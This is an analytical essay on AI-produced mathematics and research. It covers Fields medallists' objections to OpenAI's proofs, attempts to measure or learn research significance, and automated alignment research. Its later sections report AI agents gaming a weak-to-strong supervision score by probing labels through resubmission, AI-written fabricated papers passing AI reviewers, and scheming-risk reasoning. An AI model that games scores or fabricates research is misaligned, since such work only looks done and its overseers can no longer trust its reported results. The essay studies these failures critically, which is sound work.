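On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration against the race to solve famous problems. One of them, Terence Tao, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). He wrote that the medallists thought the situation was too urgent to allow time for the wider consultation behind the Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement on AI by mathematicians. More than 7,200 people had signed the medallists' declaration by 16 September.

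The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. They object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim, understanding. They say a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights, which other mathematicians would then study, discuss and simplify until a student could learn them from a textbook. Students also learn by working on problems, even those they don't solve. The medallists fear that companies will produce statements marked true or false faster than anyone can turn them into ideas. They also fear that companies won't credit the people whose work the AI used.

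The Navier–Stokes paper illustrates the complaint. It is 166 pages long but contains little of the explanation that mathematicians normally give, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who signed the declaration, compared this kind of result to reaching the summit of Everest by air instead of climbing it.

June Huh, another signatory, makes the argument more precisely in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Fields Medalist June Huh questions AI's ability*. He distinguishes a new result from a new direction of thought, and says the Navier–Stokes proof followed a line of inquiry that people had already opened. He suggests imagining an AI trained only on the mathematics available in 1900 and asking whether it could match what people achieved over the next century. For Huh, an answer matters because it lets mathematicians ask the next question.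 This standard is much more demanding than solving a problem on a list, where somebody has already asked the question.

### Gowers, Nguyen and Doğan

Gowers agreed that mathematics was in crisis but signed neither the Fields medallists' letter nor the earlier Leiden Declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he learned something from playing with differences between cubes that helped him years later. So he accepts that people learn from problems they don't solve.

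Gowers disagrees that understanding is the primary goal for everyone. Some mathematicians solve problems to understand, others seek understanding to solve problems, and many are somewhere in between. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from all of them, and he didn't want to tell people like himself that their temperament was wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him free early access to its models but has never paid him. Aaronson names Gowers among those who advised OpenAI on the October release.

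If Gowers is right, a bare answer is worth more to some mathematicians than the declaration allows. Someone who has wanted for thirty years to know whether a conjecture is true gets at least part of what she wanted when a machine proves it. But she may also have wanted to find the proof herself, and she has lost that chance.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is more critical in his reply, published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups is spread over thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested, so he sees formally verified machine proofs as more tools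 of the same kind. If AI produces more mathematics than people can study, they will have to decide what is worth understanding.

He also compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once took great skill that nobody misses now that a satellite receiver can do it. The comparison works for an engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true, just as a sailor only needs to know where the ship is, but it works less well for a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true. Mathematicians who use a theorem they haven't studied can also usually ask somebody who has, which may not be possible when a machine wrote the proof.

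M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich whose reply appeared with Nguyen's, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they criticize their own profession too little. Universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it well, and he wanted the medallists to propose changes to those rewards. His criticism seems fair. If hiring committees keep counting papers, a mathematician who spends two years explaining a machine's proof may lose a job to one who prompted a machine for twenty new proofs.

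### What mathematicians can infer from a machine's solution

Part of a famous problem's importance doesn't depend on who solves it. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, the theorems that assumed it are true too, whether or not anyone understands the conjecture's proof. The declaration gives little weight to this part of a problem's importance.

The rest came from what a solution used to signal. When good mathematicians had tried everything they knew for fifty years, a proof almost always meant that somebody had thought of something new. A machine could weaken that inference without being any less inventive than people are. Suppose there are 100 famous problems. Ninety of them need a new idea, and the other ten need only a long combination of known methods that nobody has had the patience or breadth of knowledge to try:

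| | Solves, of the 90 that need a new idea | Solves, of the 10 that need only known methods | Share of solutions with a new idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| AI system | 9 | 10 | 47% |

In this example the AI system has just as many new ideas as the mathematicians. But someone who learns only that the system has solved a famous problem should now think the proof is slightly more likely than not to contain no new idea. They would have to read the proof to find out.

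Huh's description of the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that it belongs in the middle column, and some of the evidence suggests the same of the August results. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, although OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. Human mathematicians also build on recent papers, and their proofs can still contain new ideas. The missing citations were a more serious problem than the use of recent work, because readers couldn't easily tell which ideas were the machine's.

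Sometimes a result is evidence of a new idea. From 1990 to 2024, computer scientists lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication by less than 0.005, mostly by refining one method. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a wide range of such refinements could not get it below about 2.308. If the new exponent of 2.25 is correct, the model must have used a method outside that range. This is as close as a correctness check comes to detecting novelty, and it is possible only because people had already proved what the old method could not do. For most famous problems, nobody has proved a similar limit on the existing methods.

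A new idea in a machine's proof is also of little use to mathematicians until someone can extract it. The unit-distance proof came with a companion paper by people who understood it, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the proof has already inspired further work. This is the company's own assessment, but inspiring further work is what the medallists say a solution should do. So a machine proof can lead to understanding if mathematicians are willing to study it and the text gives them enough to work with.

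### What mathematicians made of the papers

Some of the October papers seem to give readers very little. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Tom's Hardware reports similar complaints from researchers, who found nonsensical explanations and already published results. These reports concern only a few of more than 700 papers and may not be typical.

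Tom's Hardware also reported that checking everything could take years. Some mathematicians did not want to take part. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* quotes the Association for Human Mathematics, which called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI. Buckmaster said the release had upended the work of many early-career mathematicians and seemed to have wiped out their whole research programmes. If some of them leave the field, fewer people will be able to explain the machine's proofs.

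Others were more hopeful. In *Letter to young mathematicians* (2026), an open letter dated 20 November, Sinisa Slijepcevic of the University of Zagreb called the upheaval creative destruction and told young mathematicians that the world needed them more than ever. He also runs a company, and he wrote the letter with help from Anthropic's Claude. His optimism depends on people being paid to interpret and use what machines prove. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding the major results, so it may pay mathematicians to write explanations that its model did not provide.

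## Whether significance can be computed or learned by machines

A machine that could recognise important results could help mathematicians decide which of several hundred AI proofs to read first. It could also let developers reward AI systems for important work instead of for anything that passes a check. This possibility is the strongest reply to the worry about peripheral results. Computer scientists have been trying to build such a machine for fifty years, starting with rules that a programmer wrote by hand.

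### The rules in AM and HR

In *AM*, Lenat (1976) described a program of the same name that looked for interesting mathematical concepts and did not try to prove anything. He gave it 115 simple concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb. The program kept a list of possible tasks, each with reasons for doing it and a numerical priority, and always carried out the task with the highest priority.

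For any function whose outputs can be ordered, one rule directed the program to the inputs that give the most extreme outputs. For example, if the function lists a number's divisors and the lists are ordered by length, the numbers above 1 with the shortest lists are the primes. The other extreme includes numbers such as 12, which has more divisors than any smaller number. Lenat found these so interesting that he worked on them by hand, but Srinivasa Ramanujan had already studied them in 1915.

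Unexpected agreement also raised a concept's rating. AM arrived at multiplication in four ways, and multiplication's rating rose when all four turned out to be the same operation. The program also conjectured two famous statements: that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat (1977), in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of known concepts and theorems in an hour.

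But AM missed the importance of exponentiation. It defined the operation as repeated multiplication, found no obvious properties and did not explore it further. Unlike multiplication, exponentiation depends on the order of its inputs (2³ is 8 but 3² is 9), so AM's rules may have found fewer regularities in it. Mathematicians use exponentiation constantly, and Lenat lists it among the missing ideas that kept AM from getting further in number theory.

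AM's choices got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. Lenat thought that people can often judge a new concept's value only in hindsight, and that rules of thumb are often just hindsight in compact form. His rules came from mathematics that people already understood, and AM couldn't write good new rules for the subjects it reached. Lenat and Brown gave the same explanation several years later in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

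Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, found a more mechanical problem in how AM got from sets to numbers. AM replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, T, so that any two lists of three items became identical. The procedure worked only once. It could recognise only a few kinds of similarity, all fixed in advance, and could do nothing with its own output. Lenat himself then named the lists of Ts "Numbers", which made the step look more like a discovery than it was.

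It is also hard to tell how much of AM's success came from its rules about what was interesting. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) called AM's techniques "somewhat obscure". Lenat had built many of the rules into larger pieces of code, so he could not easily record what each one contributed. AM shows that rules can lead a program to concepts people already value, at least when the person who writes the rules knows those concepts.

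In the late 1990s Simon Colton and colleagues built HR, a program named after Hardy and Ramanujan. It used more explicit measures of how interesting a concept was, such as how simple its definition was, how many of the available examples it applied to, and whether it sorted them in a new way. HR came up with refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by six. Colton thought the concept was new, but two mathematicians had already defined it in 1990.

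HR's measures are easy to compute, and refactorable numbers score well on them. Hardy would probably still have grouped these numbers with 8712 and 9801, because they connect with so little else. In *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, Colton (2007) considered how far the output of such programs counts as discovery. He compared the state of the art with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's prediction that a computer would discover and prove an important theorem. A proof checker can confirm that such a theorem has been proved, but not that it is important.

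### Counting the symbols a theorem saves

Hardy's emphasis on connections suggests a more ambitious measure. A theorem could be valuable to the extent that it shortens the rest of mathematics.

Suppose a library contains ten theorems, each with a proof 100 symbols long, and the same 60-symbol argument appears in every proof. Somebody turns the shared argument into a lemma. Stating the lemma takes 20 symbols and proving it takes 60, but each of the ten proofs can now cite it in 5 symbols instead of repeating the argument. Each proof shrinks to 45 symbols, and the library shrinks from 1,000 to 20 + 60 + (10 × 45) = 530. The saving depends on how many theorems use the lemma:

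| Theorems that use the lemma | Symbols without it | Symbols with it | Symbols saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 125 | −25 |
| 2 | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 530 | 470 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 45,080 | 54,920 |

In *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, Bengio and Malkin (2024) consider the set of all provable statements, including those nobody has proved yet. They propose that a good library of theorems is short and puts many of these statements within a few proof steps. A new theorem is useful if adding it brings many more statements within reach without making the library much longer.

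This measure handles some obvious tricks well. Joining fifty theorems with "and" makes one impressive-looking theorem, but it takes about as many symbols as the original fifty. A clumsy restatement of a known theorem adds length and brings no other theorem closer. The measure would also reward a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, since many other theorems depend on it.

Bengio and Whitammer's measure does less well with results that people want for their own sake. Fermat's Last Theorem shortens few other proofs, although the attempts to prove it led to much of modern algebraic number theory. They also leave practical applications for later work, so the measure would give a theorem no credit for guaranteeing the speed of a widely used algorithm.

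A deeper difficulty is deciding which statements to count. The imagined theory of numbers that divide their own reversals would score very well, because a lemma used in 1,000 of its theorems would produce the saving in the last row of the table. Giving more weight to statements that matter could prevent this, but then the measure would depend on a prior judgement of significance.

Bengio and Whitammer accept that their measure takes too much computation to calculate directly. They suggest approximating it by looking at how, and how often, other proofs in a library use a theorem, which would be a kind of citation count. It would be better than an ordinary count in one way, because people can't cite a theorem in a formal proof merely to impress a reviewer. But a library contains only what people have chosen to put in it. When Mathlib defined neither of the quantities in the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer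 conjecture, a count there could not have shown that a theorem brought the conjecture closer to proof.

They also suggest that useful theorems tend to be surprising. If a model gives a true statement a 1 percent chance of being true, proving it provides about 6.6 bits of information, compared with about 0.01 bits if the model had given it a 99 percent chance. Before a statement is proved or disproved, its expected information is highest if the model gives it a 50 percent chance. Choosing statements this way could stop a machine from proving endless obvious results, but it could also select statements almost nobody cares about. For example, a model would give a 50 percent chance that some far-off digit of π is even.

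### Learning from citations

Developers can train a model on examples of what other researchers found useful, instead of defining significance. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most direct recent attempt in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers published through 2024, matching the papers in each pair by field and date. Their model, Scientific Judge, read the titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and predicted which paper had more citations. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

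The main test used 1,000 new pairs in which one paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. The model saw each pair twice, in both orders, and had to be right both times. Someone tossing a coin would therefore score 25 percent, not 50. The best-scoring version of Scientific Judge improved on every test:

| What the model had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
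|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers published through 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Some of the improvement in smaller versions came from learning to answer consistently. The smallest version's score rose from 5.3 percent before training to 61.9 percent after. The first score is far worse than coin-tossing, which suggests that the model often chose a paper because of its position.

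The best version of Scientific Judge had a more impressive result, but GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI, scored 81.6 percent on the main test without this training. Scientific Judge was ahead by 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be luck. It was compared mainly with other AI models, so the results don't show whether it judges papers better than experienced scientists do.

The model has learned more than which authors or topics are popular. Tong and colleagues also tested it on pairs linked to the same computer scientist, and on pairs about very similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. A version trained only on computer science papers also got better at judging mathematics and physics papers.

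A model trained on citations could be recognising good research or whatever makes an abstract attractive. Its success with review scores and online attention fits either explanation, and online attention is an even weaker sign of significance than citations are. The main test is also easier than the choices a funder faces, because the gaps between its papers are large, while NIH officials have to rank applications that are all fairly good.

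### Using the judge as a teacher

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. Scientific Thinker wrote several follow-up ideas for each starting paper. The judge compared every idea with every other, and an idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. This reward is based on expected importance and doesn't require a fixed answer, as proposed in the reply to the worry about peripheral results.

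Three large AI models, comparing ideas a model produced before and after training, picked the later ones 81.5 percent of the time. When Tong and colleagues ran the experiment with a judge that had never been trained on citations, the later ideas won 73.0 percent of the time. If 50 percent means no improvement, a judge with no citation training was enough to produce about three-quarters of the gain. Using almost any capable model as the judge may therefore have improved the ideas.

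Scientific Thinker's ideas also won 54.2 percent of comparisons with ideas from three leading models. The same three models judged the comparisons, so this figure may understate Scientific Thinker's performance if they favoured their own ideas. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no human experts rated the ideas in these comparisons and that nobody put the ideas into practice.

### What happens when people carry out the ideas

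Carrying out a research idea can change how experts rate it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write and review research ideas. The reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from AI, rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had researchers carry out ideas of both kinds, and other experts reviewed the results. Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, which removed the AI ideas' earlier advantage.

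Human experts gave the first set of ratings, so the problem was not simply that AI judges liked AI writing. The experts could not reliably tell from a proposal how good the finished project would be, and they overestimated the AI ideas more than the human ones. Training a model on those early ratings would have taught it to write proposals that sound better than they are. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments through June 2026, also concludes that generated ideas often get worse when someone implements them. Si's experiments used ideas from models that are now old, and newer models may be better at foreseeing practical problems.

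Developers could train a model to predict which ideas will work. This would save researchers a lot of wasted effort, but it wouldn't show which ideas matter. The researcher with 100 hours, for example, was much more likely to solve a peripheral problem than a central one, so a model that predicted success perfectly but ignored importance would recommend the peripheral problem.

### AI reviewers

A model that reviews papers could supply rewards for finished research. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Machado of 139 Austrian grant proposals. Human evaluators were more likely to select the proposals that people had rated as novel, but OpenAI's GPT-4o was not. The study shows that an AI reviewer can give novelty less weight than the people it would replace. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and human evaluators elsewhere have marked novel proposals down, so AI reviewers may not always be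 more conservative.

AI reviewers also have trouble with papers written to get high scores. In the BadScientist experiment, AI agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place. According to Liu and colleagues, AI review systems accepted up to 82 percent of them, and some reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still scored the paper high enough for acceptance. In another study, rewording papers without altering what they reported changed their scores.

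The fabricated papers failed on correctness, so a better check could catch some of them. Liu and colleagues cite an audit in which a reviewer found hidden flaws 53.7 percent of the time from the paper alone, and 81.5 percent of the time when it could also see the code and other records. The problem in the rewording result is harder to catch this way, because those records won't show that an introduction exaggerates the importance of true claims.

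### From prediction to reward

A model can be good at predicting citations and still be poor at judging significance. Suppose it picks the more cited of two papers 80 percent of the time, and the more cited paper is the more significant one 75 percent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model picks the more significant paper 65 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). Training it to predict citations perfectly would raise this only to 75 percent, because the more cited paper is the less significant one in the remaining 25 percent of cases.

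Even 65 percent could be useful to someone choosing what to read. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an idea's true significance and a random error, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 1,000 ideas will score about 4.6 above average. That score overstates the idea's true significance, which will still be very high, at about 2.3 above average.

Training a model against the judge is riskier, because the model can learn what causes the judge's errors. Suppose a fashionable phrase adds 5 points to an idea's score without making the idea more significant. If few people use the phrase, it will rarely affect which idea a reader picks. But a model rewarded for high scores could learn to put the phrase in every idea. The average score would then rise by 5 points without any of the ideas getting better.

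The published results don't yet show how serious this problem is. Three other AI models also preferred Scientific Thinker's ideas, which is some evidence that it had not merely found a weakness in one judge, but the models may share weaknesses. Kong and colleagues mention ARIS, a research system that worked overnight on a draft and raised its review score from 5.0 to 7.5. ARIS also ran more than 20 experiments and removed unsupported claims, so part of the improvement may have been real. Having human experts rate both drafts blind could have helped to separate better research from better presentation.

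### Where people get their taste

Optimists can reply that people also learned their taste from imperfect signals. A doctoral student learns what matters from a supervisor's reactions, reviewers' comments, and the papers others seem to be citing. All of these can be wrong, but some students still become excellent judges. Tong and colleagues appeal to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges, even though each judge has personal preferences.

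A model probably doesn't need a perfect definition of significance before it can learn anything about it. It can also learn from far more fields than one scientist can. In 1976, Lenat imagined a similar program, to which the great mathematicians of each generation would add their own rules until it held more rules than any person could.

Students learn from other people's verdicts, but also from spending months on ideas that sounded good and seeing them fail. Scientific Thinker's training left out that experience. Developers could supply some of it by having agents carry out a sample of proposed ideas and rewarding the judge for predicting what experts think of the results. This would be expensive, and would work better in machine learning, where an experiment may take a day, than in medicine, where one may take ten years.

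People also disagree. A paper that one NeurIPS committee rejects may appeal to another, and a student whose supervisor dislikes an idea can look for someone who likes it. If many research agents learned from copies of one judge, they would all neglect whatever it undervalued. Several judges trained on different signals would reduce this risk, unless they all started from similar models.

Lenat's problem with hindsight also remains. Scientific Judge learned from papers published through 2024 and did well on those from 2025, but most fields change little in a year. AM also did best close to where it started. A harder test would have a model trained only on text written by the end of 1990 predict which papers from that year would matter in 2020. If it could pick out some of the important papers that scientists of the time had overlooked, it would have learned something beyond their opinions.

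## Which verified alignment findings reduce risk

Researchers could grade the predictions of a model trained only on pre-1991 text because they know what mattered by 2020. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have no such hindsight about the systems that worry them most. A finding in their field matters if it lowers the risk from later, more capable systems, which nobody can test yet.

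A verified alignment finding can reduce risk by giving developers a method that makes a system safer, or by changing a decision, for example by showing that a system is too dangerous to release. A correct finding that does neither may still be interesting, but it is peripheral to the field's purpose.

### Evidence about systems that do not exist yet

Developers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how far the results apply to the system they care about, and that judgement can be wrong even if every experiment was correct.

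Bowkis and his co-authors at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that physicists once believed light travelled through an invisible ether, and that later experiments and Einstein's theory corrected them. But someone who is too optimistic about an AI system may discover the mistake only after the developer has released the system. This worry is strongest for failures that are rare, hidden or irreversible, and weaker for sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user, because users notice it and the developer can retrain the model.

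Adding up the evidence is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose a developer initially thinks scheming is as likely as not, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1 percent.

But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems develop their character. If the developer still sees a 20 percent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers reveal nothing, the chance of scheming is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 10 percent. More research could then help a lot or hardly at all:

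| What the developer learns next | Chance of scheming afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.1% |
| An eleventh paper that relies on the same theory and halves the odds again | 10.0% |
| A test that cuts the chance that the theory is wrong to 5% | 2.6% |

The eleventh paper could pass every check that the first ten passed. It might also be the easiest to write, so an AI agent rewarded for each verified paper would have good reason to write it. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to share more hidden assumptions than human research does, because many agents will have the same weights and training.

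### Leike's case for evaluating instead of producing

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the best-known argument for automating such research in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He thought people needed only to build an AI system that could help them make progress faster, rather than solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could then spend their time evaluating the system's research, which he claimed is much easier than producing it.

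One of Leike's examples is that shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. He also used the NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers. Writing a NeurIPS paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77 percent of accept-or-reject decisions. He added that they agreed 94 percent of the time on which papers deserved a talk or spotlight.

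The first figure is evidence of some shared judgement, since committees deciding at random would have agreed about 65 percent of the time. The second is hardly evidence of it, because each committee chose only about 3 papers in 100 for these distinctions. Two committees choosing that few at random would also have agreed about 94 percent of the time, almost always because both passed over the same paper. Leike also left open whether NeurIPS papers advance human knowledge, which is closer to the question of significance.

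His stronger argument was that if nobody can tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one, human researchers are in trouble too, because a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. Critics answered in the comments on his earlier post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, that people make honest mistakes, but an AI system that learns from reviewers' approval may learn to write whatever reviewers approve of. Another participant thought people were too easy to convince, citing the history of philosophy and cryptography.

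One commenter supposed that 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work. A proposal picked at random from the promising ones would then have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working. Another participant replied that this would also apply to human authors, who do sometimes have good ideas. The calculation shows that looking promising is not enough to make a proposal likely to work, but an AI system trained on real research would not be choosing at random.

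Leike replied that he doubted people could reject every bad proposal unaided, but he was more hopeful about people who had AI systems to point out flaws. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* also uses nutritional supplements as an example of what happens when evaluation is hard. Few buyers can tell whether a supplement works, so low-quality ones flood the market.

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), alignment researcher John Wentworth compared the plan to a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink, and won't accept that this is impossible. He thinks the client's ignorance is usually the main obstacle when people hand over thinking they couldn't do themselves. The client may accept work that only looks right, or both sides may wrongly believe they have understood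 each other.

This objection bears most directly on significance because the client's mistake comes before the work begins. An AI agent could do exactly what a confused client asked and pass every check. People can sometimes get good help with things they don't understand. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can find out afterwards whether her knee still hurts. But someone who orders research on the safety of a much more capable AI system may not be able to observe whether it worked until it is too late.

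### Carlsmith on experiments and concepts

Leike and his critics were partly talking about different kinds of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people can evaluate it. They can evaluate "number-go-up" work by checking whether a score improved. They can evaluate "normal science", in which he includes mathematics, using experiments, predictions and proofs. They evaluate "conceptual research", such as philosophy or futurism, mostly by thinking about whether the argument is right.

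Carlsmith wouldn't class Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, even though it took great conceptual insight, because physicists could test it. He thinks much alignment research is normal science, and he is fairly hopeful about automating that part. AI agents could then run many experiments on ways of supervising AI, which would help people evaluate the conceptual part.

Carlsmith's optimism seems better founded for the correctness of results than for their significance. An experiment can show that a training method makes a small model more honest, but its significance depends on how much we can learn from it about a far more capable model, which is partly a conceptual question. So even alignment research that looks like normal science often needs the kind of judgement he thinks people are worst at.

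In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong, a critic gave an example from biology. He had looked up how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after a nerve cell releases them, and found answers of about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. He believed that both measurements were repeatable but that one group of researchers was wrong about what it was measuring. If so, repeating either experiment would only have confirmed its number, without revealing the mistake.

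Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests such a mistake, further experiments can probably reveal it. The critic agreed that he could usually verify a flaw that an AI system pointed out. But he had no way to verify the system's claim that a paper was missing nothing, because a reader can check every objection on a list without learning what the list leaves out.

Carlsmith thought other sciences had the same difficulty, and that companies would work hard to solve it because they want AI systems that can do biology and engineering. The critic roughly accepted this. But another commenter pointed out that a company can ultimately judge capabilities work by revenue, and can try again if it fails. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may well be easier to automate.

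### A high score that did not carry over

Experiments in 2026 have shown what AI agents can do on alignment problems where their solutions can be scored. Anthropic announced one of these experiments in April in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the details. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small model judges which of two chatbot replies is better, and a model about eight times its size has to learn from those judgements, which are often wrong.

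The score is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the larger model would reach 80 percent with correct labels, a method that gets the larger model to 75 percent recovers 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, for about $18,000 in total, and recovered 0.97.

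The team tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging mathematics and judging computer code. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. The team then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

Anthropic tried one of the methods on its production model, and it failed. That method had scored 0.78. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* wrongly reports that it was the winning method, which scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that the attempt failed because they used too crude a way of getting the larger model's opinion. This failure doesn't show that the other methods would fail, but nobody has shown that any of them helps a production model, which would make the 0.97 matter to a developer.

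The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. They could also find a correct label by changing one answer, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Some methods that relied on patterns in the mathematics and coding data passed a test on different data, so the team recommends testing methods on entirely new datasets.

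### Ten failures that researchers can already measure

Anthropic's fellows programme has also tested agents on problems closer to those of deployed chatbots. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training). A much larger study followed in August.

For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner chose ten failures that researchers had studied widely and that a deployed model could plausibly show:

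- telling users what they want to hear
- obeying jailbreaks
- following instructions hidden in documents or other data
- seeking power
- deceiving people
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- treating people differently because of their demographic group
- revealing private information
- exploiting a measure of success instead of doing the task
- hiding uncertainty

Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. The team measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

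share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 60 to 80 out of 100 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The team combined these shares across benchmarks using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 percent but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by improving on only the easiest benchmark.

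For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. The team disqualified any method that clearly damaged the small model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods did better than the original models in almost all audits in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

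### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human competitors were 28 people who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

But unlike the agents, the people could not see their scores and improve their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. An agent with the same result would have changed its method. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error of about 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems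 and do not call this a direct comparison.

Anthropic's summary makes the contrast between AI agents and human researchers look larger than it was. It reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception while the humans closed 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over six people's ideas. Anthropic also says the best AI method did 20 percent better than the best human idea. If so, the best human idea closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

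The costs may be more informative. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the computers that trained the small models. Anthropic could get about 150 tested attempts for that amount. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200 and could provide one untested idea.

The team also gave some agents a human idea to start from. The agents did about equally well in 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without, so people may not need to suggest methods for problems of this kind. However, people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show that agents can do without human judgement about what to study.

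### What the August results show about risk

The results are good evidence that agents can reduce a known failure once people have found several ways to measure it. Having several mattered because agents that worked on a single benchmark found methods that didn't generalise. Reducing known failures is useful to developers now, and some of these improvements may help with later systems. For example, a model that no longer tells users what they want to hear would be a better critic of other models' research.

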